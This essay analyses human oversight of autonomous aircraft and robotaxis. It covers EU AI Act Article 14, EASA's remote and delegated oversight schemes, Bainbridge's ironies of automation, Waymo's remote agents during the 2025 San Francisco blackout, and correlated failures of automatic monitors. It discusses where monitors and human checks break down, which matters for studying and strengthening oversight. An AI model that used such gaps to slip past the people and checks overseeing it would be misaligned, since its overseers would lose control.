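### What aviation professionals accept

In a three-week survey that closed in January 2024, EASA asked people in the aviation industry about eight hypothetical uses of AI. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, analyses the 231 valid responses. The average score for comfort, trust and acceptance combined was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is the midpoint. Acceptance alone scored 4.34.

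According to the report's summary, two thirds of people rejected at least one use, but its detailed count is 171 of 231, or 74%. Even the higher figure is compatible with fairly mild opposition. If each person had an independent 16% chance of rejecting each of the eight uses, about three quarters would reject at least one. In practice, people who reject one use tend to reject others, so the typical rejection rate was probably higher than 16%.

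Acceptance averaged 4.27, close to neutral, for an AI that takes over and aborts a difficult landing, which was the case closest to giving a machine authority in the cockpit. Respondents were least comfortable (3.62) with an AI that replaces air traffic controllers, partly because they expected to lose the skills they would need if it failed. Asked who should be responsible when a person works in a team with an AI, 34% named the organisation that deploys it and 13% the human user.

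These results show neither that the profession shares the unions' position nor that it broadly supports autonomy, and none of the eight cases tested EASA's new form of delegated oversight. The sample also leans towards people who know the technology, since EASA recruited partly through its own AI community and 76% of respondents worked directly with AI. EASA's planned survey of the general public could reach people who are less involved with AI and have no aviation job to protect.

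### Aircraft without room for a pilot

The unions' case is strongest for airliners. Airline crews regularly deal with malfunctions, and nobody has shown that existing systems can do the second pilot's work. This justifies keeping two pilots in today's cockpits, but it doesn't show that a human must have final authority in every situation. For example, if an automatic emergency descent had to wait for a human, the delay could be fatal.

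Keeping a pilot aboard is harder to justify in an air taxi, because the pilot takes up a seat that a passenger could pay for. A small cargo drone has no seat, and making it big enough to carry a pilot would risk the pilot's life to deliver a parcel.

Much of the airline evidence doesn't carry over to such a drone. The 20% figure comes from complex aircraft whose crews manage many systems. A small drone has fewer systems and handles most faults by landing. The argument from shared risk doesn't apply either, because the pilot is safe on the ground.

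The argument about unlisted hazards does carry over. A pilot has to be watching to notice the woman waving to warn about the cable, but doesn't have to be on board. A camera picture is enough while the link works. If the link fails, only the woman on the ground can still see the cable.

An operator could therefore put the human at the pad, with a stop button that works over a short-range radio. If each landing took three minutes, a hospital that receives 40 deliveries a day would need two hours of an attendant's time daily. For deliveries to private gardens, the only possible attendant might be the customer, who has no training and may be out. An attendant also protects only that pad, so nobody would be there with a stop button if the drone diverted to a field.

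## The case that such oversight is human in name only

Suppose a Level 3B drone diverts from its pad to a field, as its fallback allows, and injures someone walking there. The operational oversight system compared the flight with every declared limit and raised no alarm. The operator's records show that the flight was under human oversight, although no attendant was in the field and no pilot was watching.

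Critics object to that entry even if the drone is safer than one with a pilot, whereas the pilots' unions mainly argue that a human makes flights safer. The critics argue that lawmakers required human oversight because they wanted something from the human, and that a machine's check lets the operator claim human oversight without providing what lawmakers wanted. They also fear that when something goes wrong, whoever is closest, such as the duty manager, will be treated as the overseer and blamed for an injury they couldn't have prevented.

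### What Article 14 requires

The label comes from Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. Its first paragraph, reproduced on the web page *AI human oversight*, requires developers to design these systems so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee them during "the period in which they are in use". The purpose, set out in the second paragraph, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The third paragraph requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to identify suitable oversight measures.

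The fourth paragraph lists what human overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes the list from the version the European Parliament approved shortly before the Act became law. The table compares the list with EASA's two arrangements.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | Remote oversight (3A) | Delegated oversight (3B) |
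|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies | Training can provide the understanding, but between alerts the system does the monitoring | Engineers can understand the limits; no person monitors the flight |
| (b) Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output | The person may come to trust the absence of alerts | Nobody is there to over-rely on it in flight, though engineers may trust the oversight system too much |
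| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Possible after an alert, if the pictures arrive in time | Possible after the flight, from the records |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Possible for the cases it flags, while the link works | A person can cancel the flight before take-off; after that only the oversight system can intervene |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely | Possible if there is a link, enough time and somewhere to land | The oversight system triggers the fallback |

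Under remote oversight, a person can do nearly everything on the list once an alert has gone out. The arrangement is weakest on the first row, because the Act expects a person to be able to detect anomalies and EASA leaves that to a machine. Under delegated oversight, a person can do most of these things only before take-off or after landing.

Sterz and colleagues read the word "effectively" in the first paragraph as a minimum that any arrangement has to reach, though they accept that not every high-risk system needs every measure in full. Defenders of delegated oversight can point to the words "appropriate and proportionate". Proportionality could excuse a missing explanation tool on a simple drone, but it's harder to see how it could excuse the absence of a person for the whole flight.

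A better defence relies on "the period in which they are in use", which could mean the drone's years in service instead of its minutes in the air. A manager who reviews the flights every week and can ground the fleet would then be overseeing the system while it is in use. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, gives a similar example. If an AI decides on employees' pay rises, the overseer might only check that the results stay within a set level of parity, without examining individual decisions. That works for pay because the company can correct an unfair rise next month, but the manager can't correct the landing in the field.

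Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a law professor at TU Dresden, reads the article more narrowly. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises her talk at a 2025 research seminar, where she explained that oversight has to take place while the system is in use. The overseer must also be able to intervene in its operation, for instance by stopping it or overriding its output. The manager can intervene in the drone service but not in the flight, so even this reading leaves some room for argument. Lauber-Rönsberg listed oversight of more autonomous AI agents as an open question.

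Recital 73 of the Act, part of the introductory text that explains the law's aims, does call for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. The boundary monitor described in earlier sections is one such constraint. However, as In Principle's commentary notes, the same recital starts from the principle that natural persons can oversee how the system functions. The constraints are among the measures that support those people, and nothing in the recital suggests that the constraints can replace them.

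### How the Act reaches aviation

Article 14 doesn't apply directly to the drone, because the Act leaves aviation safety to aviation's own rules. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that anyone writing new aviation rules for safety-related AI must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA describes its proposed amendment of November 2025 as a response to those requirements. That proposal stops at Level 2, so nobody has yet turned Article 14 into a binding aviation rule for Level 3.

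*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA designed both arrangements to satisfy Article 14, but doesn't give the reasoning. A defence would probably start from Article 14's second paragraph. If the aim is to reduce risk, and an independent system reduces it by doing the overseer's work, then the people who design, approve and audit that system have achieved that aim. EASA's paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities fits this view, since it promises "effective oversight throughout their life cycle".

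The critics' best evidence comes from the same paper, which describes human oversight as "a clear and workable human role, including training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery". Remote oversight has such a role, but under delegated oversight nobody receives an alert, overrides a decision or recovers the aircraft during the flight. Only training and responsibility remain, and the critics worry about people having responsibility without the means to act.

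### What lawmakers wanted from the human

*Better together*, an article on fairness and the AI Act, identifies three reasons in the research literature for requiring a human. People can catch errors and bias. A natural person can be accountable, whereas an AI system has no legal liability. People can bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances.

A good automatic monitor can do some of the first job, and may do it better than a person for measurable dangers such as height. It can't do the second, because the injured walker can't hold a computer to account. The pilot did the third job when a woman waved beside the pad. But the article concludes that the Act only partly turns these aims into duties, so the critics can't simply claim that Article 14 demands all three.

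Sterz and colleagues report that Green studied 41 policy documents from around the world and found that they limit purely automated decisions and stress human discretion. He objects that there is little evidence that people can do what these policies expect. If they can't, requiring human oversight mainly makes a flawed system look acceptable. He wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before a rule relies on them to do so.

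Green's argument applies to EASA's arrangements and equally to a pilot who stares at a camera picture and misses the person on the pad. That pilot's oversight is also human in name only. Anyone who rejects delegated oversight on Green's grounds therefore has to show that a human could do the job, and showing this depends partly on experiments on attention and takeover.

### Four conditions for an overseer

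Sterz and colleagues offer a more exact test. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably. They arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference. A stop button that doesn't work gives them only a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough to recognise the risk and to choose an action that would reduce it. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
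- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who is badly short of sleep may not be able to, and neither may someone whose job is so dull that any normal mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk. A manager whose bonus depends on the number of deliveries may have other priorities.

The same person must have all four. The table applies the first two to everyone who might count as the overseer of the landing in the field.

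| Person | Power over the landing | Knowledge of the landing |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who set the limits | Only through limits set months earlier | Could foresee this kind of landing, but not this one |
| Manager who can ground the fleet | Until take-off | Knows the weather and the schedule |
| Employee with a stop command but no duty to watch | Yes, while the link works | None, unless somebody phones |
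| The walker | None | Can see the drone coming down |

Everyone listed in the table may be alert and well-meaning, which would meet the last two conditions. But the employee, who has the power to stop the drone, lacks the walker's knowledge, and the walker has no power to stop it, so by this test nobody oversees the landing effectively.

The operational oversight system has some of both, but it doesn't qualify as human oversight, because Sterz and colleagues define that as supervision by at least one natural person. Without that requirement, the system would do well on self-control, since boredom can't affect it, and its "intentions" would be whatever its owner wrote into the thresholds.

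Remote oversight does much better. According to Sterz and colleagues, designing a system so that a person reviews only selected outputs can help the overseer by leaving fewer cases to examine. They describe one precise version, called conformal prediction. The machine produces a set of possible answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. It acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. People working this way were more accurate on certain tasks.

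For the cargo drone, the set for a landing pad could contain "empty", "occupied" or both. The drone lands if the set contains only "empty" and calls a pilot if it contains both. If the set has a 99% probability of containing the right answer, that answer will be missing on up to ten of 1,000 landings on average. If a person is on the pad and the set contains only "empty", the drone lands without calling anyone. The 99% is also an average over situations like those the engineers used to set up the method, so it may not hold on the first snowy day.

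### Who takes the blame

The first three conditions are also Sterz and colleagues' definition of moral responsibility. They summarise the result as

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions.

A person who couldn't prevent the injury, or didn't know about the danger, was therefore not morally responsible for failing to prevent it. If the operator's files name the duty manager as the flight's "human overseer", the title suggests a responsibility that the manager didn't have. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns about badly designed arrangements like this, which give people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm and so create an illusion of human control.

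The danger is greater under remote oversight because the records name a person. Suppose the drone alerts a pilot eight seconds before touchdown, but the pilot needs ten seconds to work out what the camera shows, as the agent did for the delivery van. The log will contain an alert, a working link and no response. An investigator with only the log might blame the pilot, even though no pilot could have answered in time.

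An operator could unintentionally make this worse by adding alerts. More alerts look like more human oversight, but each one puts a decision on the pilot's record instead of attributing it to the company's software. A log that also recorded how long the pilot had to respond, and how long pilots usually need, would show the unfairness. Designers could also use it to find alerts that come too late to be useful.

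Delegated oversight leaves no pilot to blame, so responsibility has to fall on the engineers, the manager or the company, which could be fairer. Sterz and colleagues' definition allows several parties to share responsibility, including the organisation that uses the system, if it had the necessary power and knowledge. They caution against treating the definition as a blueprint for legal liability. The law could instead hold the operator liable, which would largely answer the worry about blame, but the operator would still be calling a machine's check human oversight.

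### Control and oversight

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) think much of the confusion comes from using one word for two activities. They use "control" for operational measures taken before or during a system's use to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for work done after the event, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, repair the damage and give companies a reason to improve. Oversight can help prevent a failure only by triggering some form of control.

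In these terms, EASA's operational oversight system is misnamed, because it enforces limits during the flight and is therefore a form of control. The human oversight of a Level 3B drone would consist of the engineers who study its flight records, the operator who reports near misses and the authority that audits both. Their work can lead to a new limit or a grounded fleet, and calling it human oversight doesn't require pretending that a person watched the landing.

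Remote oversight fits their scheme almost exactly. One of their examples of oversight is anomaly detection, in which people aren't continuously involved but can step in when alerted.

Oversight after the event is the most serious reply to the critics, but Manheim and Homewood say it works well only where someone can undo the harm, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment. It can't by itself prevent a loss of control, which they find especially concerning in safety-critical systems where accidents can kill. Control then has to work without a person, and for that, they write, engineers need a formal description of all the relevant systems and of every scenario in which the limits have to apply. Engineers have such a description for a fuel injection pump but not for a field that walkers use.

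The distinction also depends on what one counts as part of the system. Manheim and Homewood use the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector. A company can describe the line and the inspector as two separate parts, or as a single system with a human in it. Similarly, if the drone's "AI system" is only the software that picks a landing site, the operational oversight system is a separate overseer. If the AI system includes both, the oversight system is part of what people are supposed to oversee, and the AI system has no overseer during flight. The choice of description makes no difference to the injured walker, which is a good reason not to let compliance depend on it.

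Manheim and Homewood want developers to document each method of supervision, including the risks it addresses, the human involvement, the conditions it relies on and the ways it can fail. For delegated oversight, the entry under human involvement would read "none during the flight". The conditions matter too, because they can stop holding when the use changes. A drone that can rely on an attendant at a hospital pad loses that safeguard once the company starts delivering to private gardens, even if its software stays the same.

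*Keeping an Eye on AI* separates the two activities less sharply. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people, with or without supporting technology, monitor a system and intervene when necessary. It recommends at least three layers of oversight. People in the real-time layer correct individual outputs, those in the systemic layer redesign or retrain the AI, and those in the compliance layer enforce rules and contracts. A Level 3B operation could have strong systemic and compliance layers, but it would have no people in its real-time layer. On this view, the drone has human oversight with a gap, which seems a fairer description than either "human oversight" or "no oversight".

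### Why compliance is hard to test

An inspector can test a stop command by pressing the button a hundred times, but it's much less obvious how to test whether a person remains aware of their tendency to over-rely on a machine. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) uses this awareness requirement as an example of what traditional compliance tests can't easily address.

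Technical standards should eventually help. But as Sterz and colleagues explain, following a standard creates only a presumption that a company complies with the Act. In a dispute, a court would still have to decide whether the oversight was effective, and Article 14 does not define "effective".

*Keeping an Eye on AI* suggests judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That means counting the harm an overseer causes as well as the harm they prevent. In an invented example, the drone's software misjudges 20 of 10,000 landings. Each misjudged landing has a one in four chance of injuring someone, and each diversion to another site has a one in a hundred chance.

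| Overseer | Misjudged landings caught | Safe landings diverted | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Careful pilot | 15 | 100 | 2.4 |
| Nervous pilot | 15 | 400 | 5.4 |
| Automatic monitor | 16 | 50 | 1.7 |

The nervous pilot catches as many errors as the careful one but causes more injuries than would occur with no overseer. An inspector who counted only the errors caught would rate the two equally. The calculation also makes machines tempting, because a company can stage thousands of landings to test a monitor, while a pilot who knows about the test will be watching for trouble.

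### A means or an end

If Article 14 requires a human only as a means to safety, the automatic monitor in the last row should satisfy the law. It prevents more injuries than the careful pilot, and the purpose stated in the article's second paragraph is to reduce risk. On this reading, lawmakers wrote "natural persons" because people were the best overseers available, and insisting on them now would lead to about seven more injuries in every 100,000 landings. Sterz and colleagues likewise say that human oversight rests on the basic assumption that it should not be an end in itself.

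The critics can accept every number in the table and still disagree, because they read the first paragraph as a requirement in its own right. When a machine may injure someone, they want a person to be able to decide otherwise and to answer for the decision. The European Cockpit Association takes a strict version of this view. Halldale reports that it wants human operators to remain the "sole decision-making authority".

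Part of the dispute disappears once one asks what purpose the human serves. If lawmakers wanted someone to be accountable, a law that makes the operator liable may be enough. If they wanted someone to notice the woman waving, a monitor would need to be shown to notice her too, which the table doesn't measure. Safety data can't settle the remaining disagreement, which is about whether a person should make such decisions even when a machine would make better ones.

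Under that reading, EASA could not describe a Level 3B flight as under human oversight, though it might still be able to allow one. Article 108 requires aviation rulemakers only to take Article 14 into account, so they could state openly that nobody oversees the flight while it is in the air and justify what they accept instead.

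## How well people respond when the system calls them

Remote oversight depends on a person who can, at short notice, understand a situation they weren't following and make the right decision. The psychologist Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this gets harder as automation gets better. Her paper deals mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, so the operator handles fewer cases, and those are the ones the designers couldn't solve.

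### Skills that fade

An experienced operator who has to bring a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, makes few adjustments and gets there smoothly. A beginner overcorrects, and the temperature swings above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may overcorrect like a beginner. When the temperature swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction.

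Knowledge of manual control also fades. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never get that experience. Waymo's remote agents at least hold driving licences, but the pilot on call for a delivery drone may never have flown one manually.

A shared call centre solves part of this problem, because its staff see the rare cases from a whole fleet. In the invented fleet, 1,000 vehicles send 500 requests an hour to twelve people. Each person answers about 42 an hour, or about 75,000 in a working year of 1,800 hours. If one request in 10,000 involves a fallen power line, each person deals with seven or eight such requests a year. Someone supervising a single vehicle would answer 900 requests a year and see a fallen line about once in eleven years.

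Sharing doesn't give people more practice with events that hit the whole fleet at once. Suppose a large power cut hits the city for one evening every five years. An operator who works 1,800 of the year's 8,760 hours has about a one in five chance of being on duty that evening, so each operator would deal with a power cut roughly once in 24 years.

### Watching and checking

Bainbridge supports remote oversight on the question of who should watch. She cites Mackworth's 1950 research on vigilance, and writes that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A pilot who watched uneventful deliveries on a screen for an eight-hour shift without a break would be past that limit for seven and a half hours. Making the pilot keep a log wouldn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She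 concludes that an automatic alarm has to do this kind of watching, and then asks who will notice when the alarm fails.

People notice odd behaviour in the things they use to control a process. The half-hour limit is therefore a bigger problem for a remote pilot who only watches than for an airline pilot who is busy flying.

People who check a machine's decisions may end up redoing the whole job. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four groups of people from psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about the work when they concentrated on borderline cases or the AI's likely mistakes. These findings come from what participants said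 about the task, which is weaker evidence than a count of the errors they caught. But Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with a computer's help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's as well.

An alert that picks out the doubtful cases avoids most of this double work, provided the alert comes early enough.

### Catching up with the situation

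Bainbridge reports that plant operators who controlled the process by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what it was doing. They were forming predictions and plans, which an operator who has to act at once must do without. Her figure describes a habit, not a measured minimum. A plant is also far more complicated than a van waiting behind a fallen branch, and the van's situation mostly stays the same while the agent studies it.

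How much a person can contribute depends on how fast things go wrong. Bainbridge would have a machine stop the process where stopping is simple and cheap. If the process can safely keep running for several minutes, a person can use that time to find the fault. A failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't build one and failure would be unacceptable, she thinks they shouldn't build the plant. Between these cases, people can buy time with responses they have practised until they are automatic. The cargo drone with two minutes of battery to spare is an in-between case, since its pilot has time to choose between prepared landing sites but not to learn about an unfamiliar town.

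Automation can also use up the available time before it calls anyone. A controller that compensates for a fault hides the fault from the operator until it can no longer compensate. Suppose one of the drone's motors loses 2% of its thrust every minute, and the flight software can make up for a loss of 20%. If the software alerts the pilot only at that limit, the alert comes after ten minutes, as the drone begins to sink. An alert at 5% would come seven and a half minutes earlier. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to watch for unusual trends too.

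### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asks a remote agent to confirm that it may go and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these confirmations out of caution in its early days, and they had worked well enough in smaller outages.

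Waymo (2026) later described the day to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid driverless rides. The city answered in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency departments. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) adds the text messages that Mayor Daniel Lurie exchanged with Waymo's chief executive. The timeline combines the three accounts.

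| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark. Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble for several hours. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews. |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo begins to recall cars, because some of its own buildings have lost power. |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down. |
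| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out for an address near 7th Street. A stopped Waymo car blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a burning building near Grant Avenue. A Waymo car blocks one of the crews. |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the car on Grant Avenue. |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher who rang Waymo about that car is still on hold. |
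| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars. |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo's chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear. |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the CPUC's definition of needing outside help. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars, up to 64 of them by the city's estimate. Waymo points out that some of the stops were ordinary traffic delays unrelated to dark traffic lights.

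The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark light, there would have been about 23 long stops for every 100 successful crossings. The driving software therefore handled the dark lights fairly well, and the weak point was the confirmation. If all 829 cars had requested confirmation at once and Waymo's 70 or so agents had done nothing else, each agent would have had about twelve requests to answer.

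The cars also lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. Waymo blames the number of requests instead. Both could have contributed, and how much each did matters because extra agents would have shortened the queue but couldn't have answered a car without a signal.

### What the stopped cars blocked

The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks the records miss many cases because staff put their normal duties first. It also accepts that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

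Waymo's hotline for emergency services failed at the same time as the confirmations. Dispatchers called it 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests from its cars. As a result, people who could see the blocked streets had trouble reaching anyone able to move the cars.

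Waymo had already had a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during an emergency and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response until the mayor sent a text.

The delayed ambulance shows that a stopped car can do harm when it waits in a traffic lane instead of at the kerb.

### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require companies to keep backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

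Waymo's main technical change was to make its cars send fewer requests. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context. A sudden rise in questions about dark traffic lights also sets off an internal alert, so staff can react sooner. Waymo gives no figures for how much the changes have reduced requests.

Marking a region as having no power replaces hundreds of separate answers with one decision that a person can easily make. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society had noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is difficult to sort out if remote staff treat each car as independent. Once the region is marked, though, the cars cross more dark traffic lights without human confirmation, so part of Waymo's solution to the overloaded human check was to give the software more authority.

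Other causes can still stop many cars at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that heavy traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026 stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio, and that some ran out of power. This doesn't show that the blackout fix failed, because the cars were stuck in traffic and nobody has shown that they were waiting for remote agents.

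Regulators have asked about the power cut but have not publicly settled what went wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo representative told the CPUC that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo wrote that it knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, but the city had records of at least four.

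San Diego's transit agency then cited the power cut when it objected to Waymo's expansion into the area. The California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and approved the expansion in August. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) finds Waymo's answers responsive and its passenger safety plan complete. It makes no finding on the cause of the December stoppages and leaves safe operation on public roads to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Shortly after the power cut, the DMV had said it was drafting rules to hold remote drivers to high standards of safety and responsiveness.

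San Francisco's mayor wants statewide standards for driverless cars during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards intended to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

### Approving what software agents do

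People have a similar job when an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with many steps, asks them to approve its actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." They say that people who approve one action after another stop paying attention and gradually lose the skills they need to spot a mistake. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to skim and accept. This is a position paper that relies on other people's research. In one study it cites, experienced programmers assumed that an agent's code was correct because it had passed its tests, which is a weakness in oversight but doesn't show that their skills had declined. In another, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity in the brain, but they were using an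 AI to write rather than supervising one. To test the main claim, researchers would need to measure how well the same people catch errors before and after months of approving an agent's actions.

### Whether the remedies work

Practice on simulated failures is the obvious remedy for fading skills. Bainbridge thinks a primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but people need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she would teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, are more sceptical. They use her idea of irony to mean a solution that makes the problem bigger, and apply it to the usual remedies, including training, procedures and design.

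These are arguments, and a trial that settled the matter would be surprisingly hard to run. Suppose 20% of untrained agents mishandle their first blackout, and training cuts that to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about

2.8² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.1² ≈ 196

people in each group. That makes almost 400 people, and each of them can have a first blackout only once. If 70 agents are on duty around the clock and each works 40 hours a week, Waymo needs about 300 agents in total, so even the largest American robotaxi company couldn't run this trial with its own staff. A much stronger effect would be easier to find. If training cut the failures from 30% to 5%, 33 people in each group would be enough.

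Testing the organisation takes fewer resources than testing individual skill. SFMTA wants the state to require companies to draw up emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to rehearse them with the city in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on the road. An afternoon exercise in which twenty dispatchers called the hotline at once would probably have exposed the problem the city had in December.

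Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the decisions that people review, which would at least measure whether reviewers are still paying attention. If a company planted an error in one request out of 100, an agent who answers 42 requests an hour would see 300 planted errors in about 18 working weeks. If the agent caught all 300, the company could claim with 95% confidence that the agent misses fewer than 1% of errors of that kind. The company would have to keep the number of planted errors low, because Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a system whose failure rate has been raised artificially.

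The power cut suggests that a fixed limit on vehicles per person is a poor safeguard, though it would shorten ordinary queues. With about 43 cars per agent, Waymo's cars usually got their confirmations promptly. A limit of about 20 cars per agent would have doubled the staff, and a tenfold surge would still have overwhelmed them. Waymo gives the number of long stops but not the number of requests, so outsiders can't work out how many agents would have been enough.

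Alerts that carry more context should save people time because they leave less to work out. But they often include a proposed answer, and research cited by Mitchell and colleagues has found that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. An operator could show the pictures first and hold back the proposal until the agent has recorded a view. If this added five seconds to a one-minute request, it would increase the workload by about 8%. There is also early evidence that people like a system less when it discourages over-reliance, so agents and managers might be tempted to switch the feature off.

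### What to ask of a person on call

The power cut provides direct evidence for the second and third rows of the table. The other judgements are less certain because they rest on Bainbridge's reasoning and on comparisons with driving.

| Task | Prospects | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read a handwritten detour sign for a parked van | Good | The scene waits, and staff get plenty of practice with such requests |
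| Recognise that a whole district has a blackout | Good, if somebody has the job of looking | One decision covers every car |
| Confirm this separately for hundreds of cars | Poor | The requests arrive faster than people can answer them |
| Choose between prepared landing sites in two minutes | Uncertain | There is time for a simple choice but not for a thorough look |
| Take manual control of a drone that is already sinking | Poor | The pilot is out of practice and has no time to catch up |
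| Notice a hazard that has triggered no alert | Very poor | Nobody is looking |

EASA's question of whether the human role is realistic therefore needs a separate answer for each kind of alert. Applicants could show how long the person has to respond, how long people of ordinary skill need, and how many such alerts could arrive at once.

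## Whether automatic monitors fail separately, and their record

Delegated oversight works only if the operational oversight system gets a situation right when the AI gets it wrong. Even two very reliable systems can fail this test, because both may go wrong in the same situations.

Suppose the cargo drone's detector and a second detector in the oversight system each misread one landing in 1,000. It's tempting to multiply the two rates and expect both to fail together once in a million landings. But suppose also that 1% of landings are hard, for example because snow covers the pad, and that each detector misreads a tenth of the hard landings and none of the others. Each detector still fails once in 1,000 landings, but both fail together with probability

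0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or once in 10,000. A fleet that makes 100 deliveries a day would expect this every 100 days instead of every 27 years. If one detector has misread the pad, the landing must be a hard one, so the other has a one in ten chance of misreading it too.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula:

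P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + covariance.

The covariance measures how much the situations that are hard for one system overlap with those that are hard for the other. In the example it is 0.000099, so it accounts for 99% of the joint failures. In the table below, each detector's failure rate stays at one in 1,000 landings, and only the overlap between their hard landings changes.

| Hard landings that the two detectors share | How often both fail |
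|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 |
| Half | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1%, as chance alone would produce | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| None | Never |

A second detector with different weaknesses can therefore be more useful than one that makes fewer errors. A thermal camera can pick out a person on a snowy pad but may struggle on a hot afternoon, when the concrete is as warm as skin.

The two systems can also share a part. If one battery powers both detectors, or both rely on one camera, a single fault disables them together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

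### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped that versions of the same program written by different people would fail separately. The computer would run all the versions and use the majority's answer. The Airbus A310, for example, used two programs to control its slats and flaps. Knight and Leveson tested this idea on a large scale in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

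Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Between May and September 1984, the researchers ran all 27 on a million new tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been tested on several million.

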